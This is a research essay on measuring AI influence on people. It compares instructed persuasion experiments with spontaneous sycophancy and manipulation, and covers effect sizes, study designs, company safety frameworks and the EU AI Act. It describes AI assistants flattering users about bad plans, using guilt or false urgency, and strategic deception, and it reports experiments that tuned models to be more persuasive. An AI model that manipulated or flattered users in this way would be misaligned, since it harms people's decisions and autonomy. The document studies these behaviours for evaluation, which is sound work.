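# Instructed Persuasion and Spontaneous Manipulation: How to Measure AI Influence on People

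## What it means to measure AI influence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, influence people in two different situations. In the first, someone instructs the model to change people's minds. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues. They randomly assigned voters to chatbots that promoted one presidential candidate or the other, then measured whether the voters' opinions and voting intentions had changed. In the second situation, nobody instructs the model to persuade. For example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she should put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and it tells her the plan is bold and well thought out, even though the plan is bad.

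We can learn little about the second situation from even a careful study of the first. The voter experiment measures how far a chatbot can move people when the experimenter has supplied both the aim and the direction. It doesn't estimate how often an assistant praises bad plans. Its measure also suits the second situation badly, because it records movement towards an assigned side, and the woman with the savings may not move at all. She liked the plan before the conversation and still likes it afterwards, but the chatbot has taken away an occasion to doubt it.

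### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) sets out a taxonomy that later experiments build on. Its broadest term is influence, which includes coercion, such as a threat of violence; exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of somebody's circumstances; and persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist.

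Persuasion is any communication that aims at or works by changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether by fair means or not. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons. Some authors use "persuasion" only for this fair kind, but *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives a practical reason for the wider use: a person or AI system instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix fair and unfair means, and often no clear line divides them. The line is unclear, for example, when a speaker picks only the true facts that favour one side.

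Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example through false urgency, guilt or deception. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most of their accounts into three families, and each faces counterexamples. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason by staying hidden. This covers a surgeon who steers a patient by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, but it misses nagging and guilt trips, which the target usually notices. The second defines manipulation as trickery, which includes guilt trips because they induce guilt that the situation does not warrant, but still excludes nagging. The third defines it as pressure, which covers nagging well but does not readily explain the surgeon's case.

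Anne Barnhill, one of the philosophers in Noggle's survey, argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that led someone to call it manipulative and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Experimenters do much the same when they list manipulative cues, which are identifiable moves in a reply, such as an appeal to guilt, that count as evidence of manipulation. The list still depends on the definition. Jones and Bergen make covertness part of manipulation, which on a strict reading excludes an open guilt trip, while *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) includes appeals to guilt among its eight cues.

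Deception is manipulation that works by causing false beliefs. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a seller can play on a customer's fear without saying anything untrue. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or a fair judgement support. El-Sayed and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a model adjusting its answers to match the user's view whether or not that view is correct, and they list it among the features that build trust and rapport. The broader definition also covers the restaurant example, where the user has asked for a judgement and no single fact is in dispute. Sycophancy overlaps with manipulation, but some sycophancy isn't manipulative. An assistant that goes along with a user's wrong arithmetic is sycophantic, even though it has put no pressure on anyone.

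### Why researchers count behaviours and effects

Accusing a person of manipulation or lying is partly a claim about their intentions. On one widely accepted definition, lying means making a statement you disbelieve so that someone else will believe it. Jones and Bergen describe, but do not try to settle, a dispute over whether language models can have beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers hold that these models have the causal and historical links to the world needed for both. Others hold that the models learn patterns in the form of language and lack the contact with meaning that a belief requires.

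In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose a less demanding definition of intent: a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Even this is hard to test. One formal version requires the action to be at least as good as every alternative, according to the agent's own model of the world and its own utility function (its ranking of outcomes), and researchers cannot readily determine either for a language model. Manipulative behaviour also doesn't require a plan. A model may have learned it from examples in its training text, and training that rewards approval or clicks can favour manipulation that no designer wanted.

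*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other places to look for the intention: the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the effects that somebody should have foreseen. This may help a court assign blame, but it helps an experimenter less, because two identical replies would get different labels if the companies behind them had different motives.

Most researchers measure what they can observe, either tactics in a transcript or changes in people. The definition in El-Sayed and colleagues suits this approach because it does not depend on the speaker's state of mind. Under this definition, an output is manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making.

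A measure that ignores intention misses the difference between a false statement that a model produces at random and one that it produces only when it has an incentive to, since the two look alike in a transcript. Jones and Bergen call the latter strategic deception, and an experimenter can detect it only by varying the incentive and checking whether the falsehoods change with it. A count based on a broad list of persuasive techniques also includes statements that many readers would call comfort. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) give the example of a chatbot that tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, which they class as a persuasive technique called social proof. The statement is still spontaneous influence, meaning influence that no user, operator or experimenter asked the model to exert. Whether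 it is objectionable is a separate judgement, which Poungpeth and colleagues leave to experts in the field concerned.

### Capability, propensity and effect

Capability is what a model can achieve when someone instructs and helps it to do something. For example, a shop owner might instruct a chatbot to talk hesitant customers into buying an extended warranty, and the chatbot might find arguments that work. Propensity is how often a model does something without being told to, in a stated range of situations. When customers only ask what the warranty covers, this could be how often the chatbot tells them they will regret leaving without it. Effect is the change in a person's beliefs or actions that the AI causes, measured against a stated comparison group. One could test whether customers who consult the chatbot buy the warranty more often than similar customers who read the leaflet.

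Any of these can be high while another is low. A chatbot may be able to sell warranties but never try, or it may press every customer so clumsily that nobody buys one. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

AI safety researchers distinguished capability from propensity before most of these experiments existed. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed dangerous capability evaluations, to test what harm a model could do, and alignment evaluations, to test its propensity to do it. They listed persuasion and manipulation among the capabilities, alongside cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused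 it or that it pursued goals of its own. For catastrophic risks, it makes sense to assume the worst about propensity and test capability first. That approach is a poor guide to everyday flattery, because there we mainly want to know how often it happens.

A test that instructs a model to persuade measures its willingness to try as well as its ability. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) point this out in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, and distinguish both from the model's tendency to persuade unasked. A model that declines to argue for a falsehood gets a low score however well it could have argued. Its refusal is not proof of good conduct, either. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) observes that two models can both refuse an openly manipulative request and earn the same low-risk score, yet behave very differently when the request looks like ordinary advocacy.

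Propensity also has a different shape from capability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model in test theory, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability of the test taker, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The chance of success never falls as ability rises. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only while θ lies inside a band. Encouragement from an assistant fits this pattern, since too little discourages someone with a sound plan and too much is sycophantic. Where the band lies depends on the case, which is why they object to measures that average a tendency over whatever prompts the benchmark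 happens to contain.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking even if the result is good. On this account, fair argument does no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI may use good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person may then develop an eating disorder.

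Philosophers disagree about whether it is wrong to manipulate people for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that other considerations can defeat or outweigh this presumption. It also describes the opposing view of Shlomo Cohen, who counts much everyday tact as manipulation and denies that manipulation is typically bad. Someone who agrees with Cohen can still use a count of manipulative cues, but will not treat every cue as harmful.

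Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The second proxy is looser, because a changed belief harms a person only if the change goes against that person's interests. Experimenters cannot ethically cause real harm to test this, so participants in the study made choices about invented investment funds and food supplements.

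### The experimental vocabulary

A system prompt is the text that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. It sets the model's role and rules, and the user normally does not see it. Most experiments on instructed persuasion put the instruction there. An experimenter can change a few lines to compare a model told to use guilt and fear with the same model told only which side to argue.

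In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get which treatment, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. If they later differ by more than luck would explain, the researcher can attribute the difference to the treatment. Having a comparison group matters most for sycophancy, where comparing the same person before and after may show no change. If the woman with the restaurant plan would have become less enthusiastic about it after talking to a franker adviser, the flattery had an effect, but researchers would need a comparison group to detect it.

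What a result means depends on the comparison group. In a placebo conversation, people chat with the same kind of model about something unrelated, which controls for the effect of merely talking to a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their comparison group information cards to turn over, and the cards were one-sided, as the chatbot was. A null result there would mean that the chatbot influenced people no more than one-sided reading did, but such reading could itself influence people a good deal.

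Researchers report effects in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Suppose support for a policy is measured from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25. If the treated group ends up 5 points higher than the comparison group, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. This unit lets researchers compare studies that use different questionnaires, but it does not make their outcomes equivalent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers studies that measured attitude change, intentions, compliance, support for a policy, and even how effective people thought a message was, and it cautions that these may differ in how closely they relate to actual behaviour.

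The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is the odds ratio. If 20 of 100 people in the comparison group sign a petition, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 30 of 100 sign after talking to the chatbot, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 1.7, where 1.0 would mean no difference. Signatures rose by 50%, from 20 to 30, though readers often misread a ratio of 1.7 as a 70% rise.

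An AI judge is a language model that labels another model's replies, such as by marking each one that contains an appeal to fear. This makes it practical to count such features across thousands of replies. The labels are useful only to the extent that they agree with careful human labels, so a study should report how well they agree. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human annotations on 499 replies to test their judge, and this test supports its counts in only one domain, public policy.

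### Why instructed studies came to dominate

Poungpeth and colleagues observe that earlier work on how models persuade focused on explicit instructions, in settings such as debates, propaganda and political messaging, and overlooked everyday use. This is partly because instructed persuasion is easier to study. The experimenter chooses the topic and the side, so they can write the outcome question in advance, and the chatbot replaces a staff of trained interviewers. In *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026) had an AI interviewer hold every conversation in a trial with 2,719 social media users, which let them deliver each version of the intervention in a standard form at that scale. An experimenter can cut costs further by replacing the participants with a simulated listener, but then learns nothing directly about people.

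Instructed persuasion also takes a smaller sample to detect than spontaneous influence. A simple two-group trial needs about 16/d² people per group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. An instructed chatbot argues in every conversation, so if its arguments move people by 0.4 standard deviations, 100 people per group are enough. A default assistant is a model running as its users normally meet it, asked only to help. If it exerts the same influence unprompted in one conversation out of ten, the average effect falls to 0.04 and the trial needs 10,000 people per group. Influence is even harder to detect when its direction varies. An instructed chatbot pushes everyone in its group the same way, but an assistant that agrees with whatever each user already thinks pushes some people up the scale and others down it,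 so the average shift can be zero even if everyone has moved.

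## Choosing a study design for the claim to be supported

An instructed study's lower cost is a reason to run one only if the study can support the claim. Researchers should therefore write down the claim first, including who instructs the model and what the comparison group does instead. The claims "this chatbot could help a fraudster" and "this chatbot pushes customers into bad purchases" need different experiments, even if both use the same model and questionnaire.

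### Four levels of instruction

An experimenter can give a model detailed instructions to manipulate, no instructions at all, or something in between. The table shows four levels of instruction, using the example of a conversation about an extended warranty for a washing machine.

| What the model receives | Example | Threat it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An order to manipulate, with named tactics | "Sell the warranty. Make the customer fear a breakdown and say the offer ends tonight." | A malicious user, such as a fraudster selling worthless cover |
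| 2. A side to advance, by means of its own choosing | "Persuade the customer to buy the warranty." | A company steering its chatbot |
| 3. An interest, but no request to influence anyone | "You answer questions for a shop that makes most of its profit on warranties." | A commercial operator with something to gain |
| 4. A request for help and nothing else | A person asks a general assistant whether the warranty is worth buying. | An ordinary assistant |

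An experiment that tells the model which tactics to use measures how well it can carry them out. A real fraudster would try many wordings and might use a model with its safeguards removed, so the experimenter has to try hard too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for detecting dangerous abilities before release, sets a standard for this in the areas it tracks, such as help with biological weapons. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might get out of the model. A test of how often an ordinary assistant manipulates people should instead use the version they actually meet, with its refusals and usual system prompt, because these affect the result.

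In a goal-only condition, the experimenter gives the model a side or an objective to advance, without telling it to manipulate, and observes whether it argues fairly or applies pressure. This works only if the prompt leaves the model free to choose its methods. Akbulut and colleagues ran one condition with named tactics and one without, but in the second they also told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. We can therefore learn little from that condition about whether the model would lie for its side without that instruction.

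In a weaker goal-only condition, the prompt includes a sentence about the shop's profit but no request to sell. The model can infer from it that the shop would welcome a sale. Such prompts are hard to write because a small addition turns them into instructions. For example, most readers would take a statement that the manager reviews the chatbot's sales every week as an instruction to sell. One safeguard is to run the same customer questions with and without the sentence about profit, and to attribute only the difference in behaviour to the shop's interest.

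When the model's only task is to help, the user's message also needs to be written so that it doesn't request the behavior being measured. "Tell me I'm right to buy this" is a request for validation, so agreement is no longer spontaneous. Test prompts full of such messages would measure obedience to users more than the assistant's own tendencies.

The threats in the table are only typical cases. A company may name tactics in its prompt, and a fraudster may just ask the model to make a sale. The design depends on the prompt the model receives, so researchers should publish their prompts in full. Two studies described as testing a model "without instructing it to manipulate" may have used very different prompts.

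### The comparison behind each claim

Let Y be the outcome, such as a rating of the warranty from 0 to 100, and let E[Y | condition] be its average among people whom chance assigned to that condition. Most instructed studies estimate

E[Y | persuading model] − E[Y | placebo conversation].

Comparing persuasive chats with chats about something unrelated measures the effect of the model's persuasion. This comparison suits a claim about misuse, because it shows what someone gains by using the model to persuade people who would otherwise have heard no pitch. It does not show that the model is more persuasive than a salesman or a leaflet.

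For an ordinary assistant, people would usually have asked someone or looked somewhere else. The relevant contrast is

E[Y | default assistant] − E[Y | usual source].

The measured effect of an assistant depends heavily on the source people would usually consult instead. Suppose 40 of 100 people buy the warranty after asking the assistant, 35 of 100 after reading a consumer leaflet, and 60 of 100 after talking to a salesman. The assistant raises purchases by 5 percentage points compared with the leaflet and lowers them by 20 points compared with the salesman. Both figures are correct, so a report that leaves out the comparison group could make the assistant look harmful by citing the first or protective by citing the second.

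Claims about propensity need a probability instead:

P(manipulative act | ordinary prompts).

Researchers can use transcripts alone to estimate how often an assistant acts manipulatively without being instructed to. They have to say which prompts count as ordinary, what counts as a manipulative act, and whether the rate is per reply or per conversation. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing a false claim of urgency, independently of the others, then a conversation with ten replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one. The same assistant could therefore be reported as having a rate of 2% or 18%.

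None of these quantities isolates the effect of the manipulative act. An instructed chatbot may pressure a customer and also give good reasons, and a placebo comparison credits the model with the effect of both. To separate them, the experimenter would compare two versions of the same reply:

E[Y | reply with the act] − E[Y | same reply without it].

For example, one group might read the assistant's full answer about the warranty, while the other reads the same answer without the sentence "you will regret it if the machine breaks."

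### Combining rate and effect

Someone who wants to know how much influence an assistant has on its users needs to combine these quantities. An opening is a conversation in which the act could occur, such as one where a person is weighing a purchase. Then

average influence per conversation = s × r × e,

where s is the share of conversations with an opening, r is the rate of the act when there is an opening, and e is the average effect of each act. The formula assumes at most one act per conversation. With more, r becomes the average number of acts per opening.

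Suppose a hypothetical model A manipulates in only 0.1% of openings but moves people 12 points on a 100-point scale when it does, while model B manipulates in 10% of openings and moves people 3 points. Per opening, model A's influence averages 0.001 × 12 = 0.012 points, and model B's averages 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 points, which is 25 times as much. If 5% of conversations contain an opening, a million conversations contain 50,000 openings, in which model A manipulates 50 people and model B manipulates 5,000.

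An instructed study would rank the models in the opposite order. A fraudster orders the manipulation in every conversation, so s and r both rise to 1 if the models obey, and model A moves people four times as far as model B. Both rankings are correct, so which model a regulator should worry about more depends on the concern: model A for fraud, model B for the everyday influence of assistants. Model A would match model B's everyday influence only if its rate rose to 2.5% of openings.

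The average can also be the wrong summary. Suppose people buy the warranty only if their rating rises by at least 10 points, and everyone responds by the average amount. Model A then sells 50 warranties in a million conversations and model B sells none, although model B raises far more people's ratings. If only large shifts cause harm, a study should report how many people shifted that far as well as the average.

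The formula also requires its three numbers to be compatible. A researcher who takes e from an instructed trial and r from an audit of ordinary replies assumes that an act has the same effect in both settings. This will often overstate the act's effect in ordinary replies, because an instructed chatbot may spend a whole conversation arguing its case, while a default assistant slips in one sentence. It could also understate the effect if people are less guarded with an assistant they chose to consult.

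Rates also depend on how the researcher defines an opening. Suppose one team counts only conversations about a specific purchase, and another counts every conversation about money. If the second definition covers twice as many conversations but includes no additional manipulative acts, s doubles, r halves, and their product stays the same. But anyone comparing the two teams' values of r would conclude that one assistant manipulates twice as often as the other.

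Low rates are also easy to miss. In a test of 1,000 openings, model A has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of never manipulating. The same test would almost always detect manipulation by model B, so it could rank the two models correctly and still suggest that model A never manipulates.

### Which designs support which conclusions

The table below applies to positive results from well-run studies, and only to the topics, languages and kinds of people that they covered.

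| Design | Someone can use the model to move people | The model manipulates when it has a side or an interest | The default assistant manipulates at a stated rate | Consulting the default assistant changes what people believe or do | A stated amount of influence reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named tactics; people compared with a placebo group | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
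| A side to advance; people compared with a placebo group; replies labelled | Supported | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| An interest but no request; replies labelled; no participants | Unsupported | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Default assistant; prompts written by researchers; replies labelled | Unsupported | Unsupported | Partly supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
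| Default assistant; sample of real conversations; replies labelled | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported | Partly supported |
| Default assistant; people compared with a group using their usual source | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported | Partly supported |

A test that gives the model an interest partly supports a claim about the rate, because some people use an assistant through a shop's chat window, with a system prompt much like the one in the test. The result doesn't apply to people who use a general assistant at home. Similarly, prompts written by researchers can cover situations that matter, such as a user in debt, but they don't show how often those situations arise.

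A trial with people can show that an assistant changes their choices without showing that it manipulated them, because it may have given them better information than they would otherwise have had. Connecting the change to manipulation requires replies labelled for manipulation and, ideally, a comparison with the same replies minus the suspect sentences. Labelled replies alone can show that the assistant applied pressure, but not that anyone gave way to it.

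No design in the table fully supports a claim about the total influence on users. A sample of real conversations supplies s and r but not e. A trial measures how the assistant affects people who consult it on the chosen topic, but not how many people consult it on that topic outside the trial. To make this claim, a researcher has to combine results from different studies and defend the assumption that they are compatible.

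Null results support weaker conclusions than positive ones. If a model told to use specific tactics fails to influence anyone, it may have refused to use them, or the experimenter may have written a poor prompt. If a trial of the default assistant finds no average effect, participants may have shifted in opposite directions, so that the changes cancelled out.

### What company frameworks ask for

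AI companies publish policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its policy (Google DeepMind, 2025). A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under the current version of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind labels the level exploratory and says that it may change substantially.

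The framework classifies this risk as misuse, so the claim to be supported is about capability. A trial that gives the model named tactics or a side to advance can supply evidence, provided that the comparison group uses no AI. The one-sided information cards that Akbulut and colleagues gave their comparison group meet this condition, whereas a placebo conversation with a chatbot would not. But even a large effect on participants would not show that a model had crossed the threshold. That conclusion would also require an argument that the shift in ratings would lead to severe harm across a society, which no trial of this kind can measure.

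In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) also describes Google DeepMind's experiments as simulated misuse, in which researchers explicitly prompted the model to manipulate people. King notes that behaviour in these controlled settings does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The researchers also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics without being explicitly told to, but this count plays little part in the formal decision. The framework mentions propensities in its description of how the company identifies risks and in its rules for models that might escape human control, but does not list them among the factors for accepting a misuse risk.

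The invented model B could easily pass under these rules. It manipulates 5,000 people in a million conversations, but its risk counts as acceptable if, no matter who uses it, it cannot cause severe harm. This is because the framework is meant to catch severe risks, and Google DeepMind says that other company practices address the rest. A model "below the critical capability level" may therefore still manipulate its users.

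OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks in the 15 April 2025 version of its framework. An earlier beta version had tracked it as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate in its harm or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and that many of the risks from persuasion needed solutions at the level of systems or society. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning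 or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. There is a reasonable case for the decision on OpenAI's own terms, since influence that builds up over many conversations rarely causes immediate harm on that scale. But the decision is not evidence of how well or how often OpenAI's models persuade people.

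Harmful manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other three risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before it. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

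The preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations. A campaign's success depends on who runs it, how many accounts they control and who reads the output, none of which a test of the model can reveal. Monitoring could also measure an assistant's everyday behaviour, but only if it is designed to do so. A system built to find accounts running coordinated campaigns will not detect an assistant flattering a woman about her restaurant. Monitoring also can't detect a behaviour until people have already encountered it.

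### What EU law asks for

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with either "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and the words about effect came later. This matters for the choice of study design because a law that covered only intended manipulation would hardly apply to an ordinary assistant that manipulates people without being asked to.

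The European Commission confirms the broader reading in its guidelines on the Act's prohibitions. The ban can apply when no human intended the manipulation, for example when the model learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or when people rated it highly for using them during training. The Commission also allows that the objective may be the system's own. So the law can reach all four levels of instruction. The guidelines are not binding, and their announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

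The ban is broad about intention, but it applies only when several conditions are all met. Someone must have put the system on the market or into use, and the system must use one of the listed techniques. The technique must substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm.

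Each condition calls for different evidence. Labelled replies can show that an assistant uses a technique, but a high count of manipulative cues doesn't establish a breach. The natural way to test the condition about people's decisions is to compare the assistant with and without the technique. If the woman with the restaurant plan would have invested her savings without the chatbot's praise, that condition isn't met. If a franker answer would have stopped her, it may be met, but an authority would still have to find that the praise counted as a manipulative or deceptive technique.

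The proof does not require a precise estimate of the effect. The Commission points to EU consumer law as a guide, under which it is enough that a practice is likely to distort the average consumer's decision. Authorities would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the group concerned, but they may look at particular individuals when an AI system tailors its messages or harms vulnerable people. A trial that reports only the average effect on all participants could miss the effects on those individuals.

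The guidelines also exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harms that are reasonably likely. They don't give a rate at which manipulation stops being incidental. A provider whose audit found one manipulative act in 10,000 openings would presumably have a better argument than one whose audit found one in ten, so a measured propensity could matter in court even though the word "propensity" doesn't appear in Article 5.

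No one has yet tested these readings in practice. The ban took effect in February 2025, and authorities could enforce it from August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In another post in the same series, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes an amending regulation that adds two prohibitions to Article 5, applicable from 2 December 2026.

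The EU's rules for companies that develop general-purpose models also refer explicitly to propensity. Providers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to comply with these rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also demonstrate compliance by other means, and the Commission begins enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), companies that sign the code must always identify harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. When they look for other systemic risks, they must consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, meaning what its deployment enables it to do.

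The code covers a broad range of propensities. The law firm BCLP lists misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias among its examples. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example. A company could measure all of these and still not know how often its assistant uses guilt or false urgency. But a company that relied only on trials with named tactics would struggle to claim that it had examined propensities at all.

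Tools for measuring propensities are still new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the code as a reason to study propensities and provides test questions for 28 of them, including Machiavellianism. Each question describes a situation and offers a model three actions, one of which expresses the tendency. A language model wrote the questions, and each came with a label for the range of the tendency over which the unbiased action was the right answer. A second language model judged that range without seeing the label. Its range matched the label exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one step at both ends for 83.2%. This comparison checks the test questions and doesn't yet measure the propensity of any AI system. Even a well-validated questionnaire would record which action a model picks from a list, and that may differ from what the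 model writes to a customer who asks about a warranty.

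## Reading experiments that instruct a model to persuade

Most instructed persuasion studies follow similar steps, and each step holds constant something that varies in ordinary use. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 19 models, 707 political issues and samples totalling 76,977.

### The standard experiment, step by step

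The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. They earned a fixed fee after two turns of conversation and could then leave. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, which suggests that many of them found it interesting. But they had all signed up for a study, whereas someone using an assistant at home may never choose to bring up politics.

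The researchers then assigned each person an issue. For the first experiment, they picked statements with moderate public support so that opinions had room to change. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instead let participants name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. This let them compare how arguments for and against a theory affected similar people, but it left out firm believers and sceptics, who also use AI assistants.

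Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Adjusting for this first rating makes the estimates more precise. But everyone had also stated an opinion before reading the model's first reply, whereas a person who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar tax may have no opinion yet and may adopt the one in the answer.

The system prompt gave the model a position to argue for and usually a strategy. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This warning, which users of an ordinary assistant don't get, may have made participants more guarded or more willing to play along.

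Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of them again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained. That is a lot for one short conversation, but the headline figures in these studies measure the immediate effect. People who ask an assistant for advice often have time to hear from others before they act.

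The last element is a comparison group. Some researchers give this group a placebo conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used an unrelated video or a blank page instead. Costello and colleagues left this group out because earlier studies with the same procedure had found almost no change among people who chatted about something unrelated. In their first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points among people whose chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points among people whose chatbot argued against it. Random assignment supports a causal claim only about the 25.7-point gap between the two groups, so treating the rise and the fall as separate effects relies on the earlier studies.

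### What makes an instructed model more persuasive

Across the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tested, a conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position. Much of their work investigated what raises that figure.

The researchers wrote eight prompts. The plainest told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and others asked for storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, or careful listening before any argument. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence had the largest effect, 27% larger than the plain prompt's (10.6 points versus 8.3). The prompts that asked for moral appeals or careful listening had smaller effects than the plain prompt.

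The team also trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, the gain was only 0.6 points.

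A developer's ordinary updates can affect a model's persuasiveness more than extra computing power or personalization. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were the same size. The team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4.

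Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the variation in persuasion to how much information the models gave. Models persuaded more in the conditions where they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* attributes the persuasion in this study and the voter study more to an accumulation of fact-based claims than to psychological manipulation.

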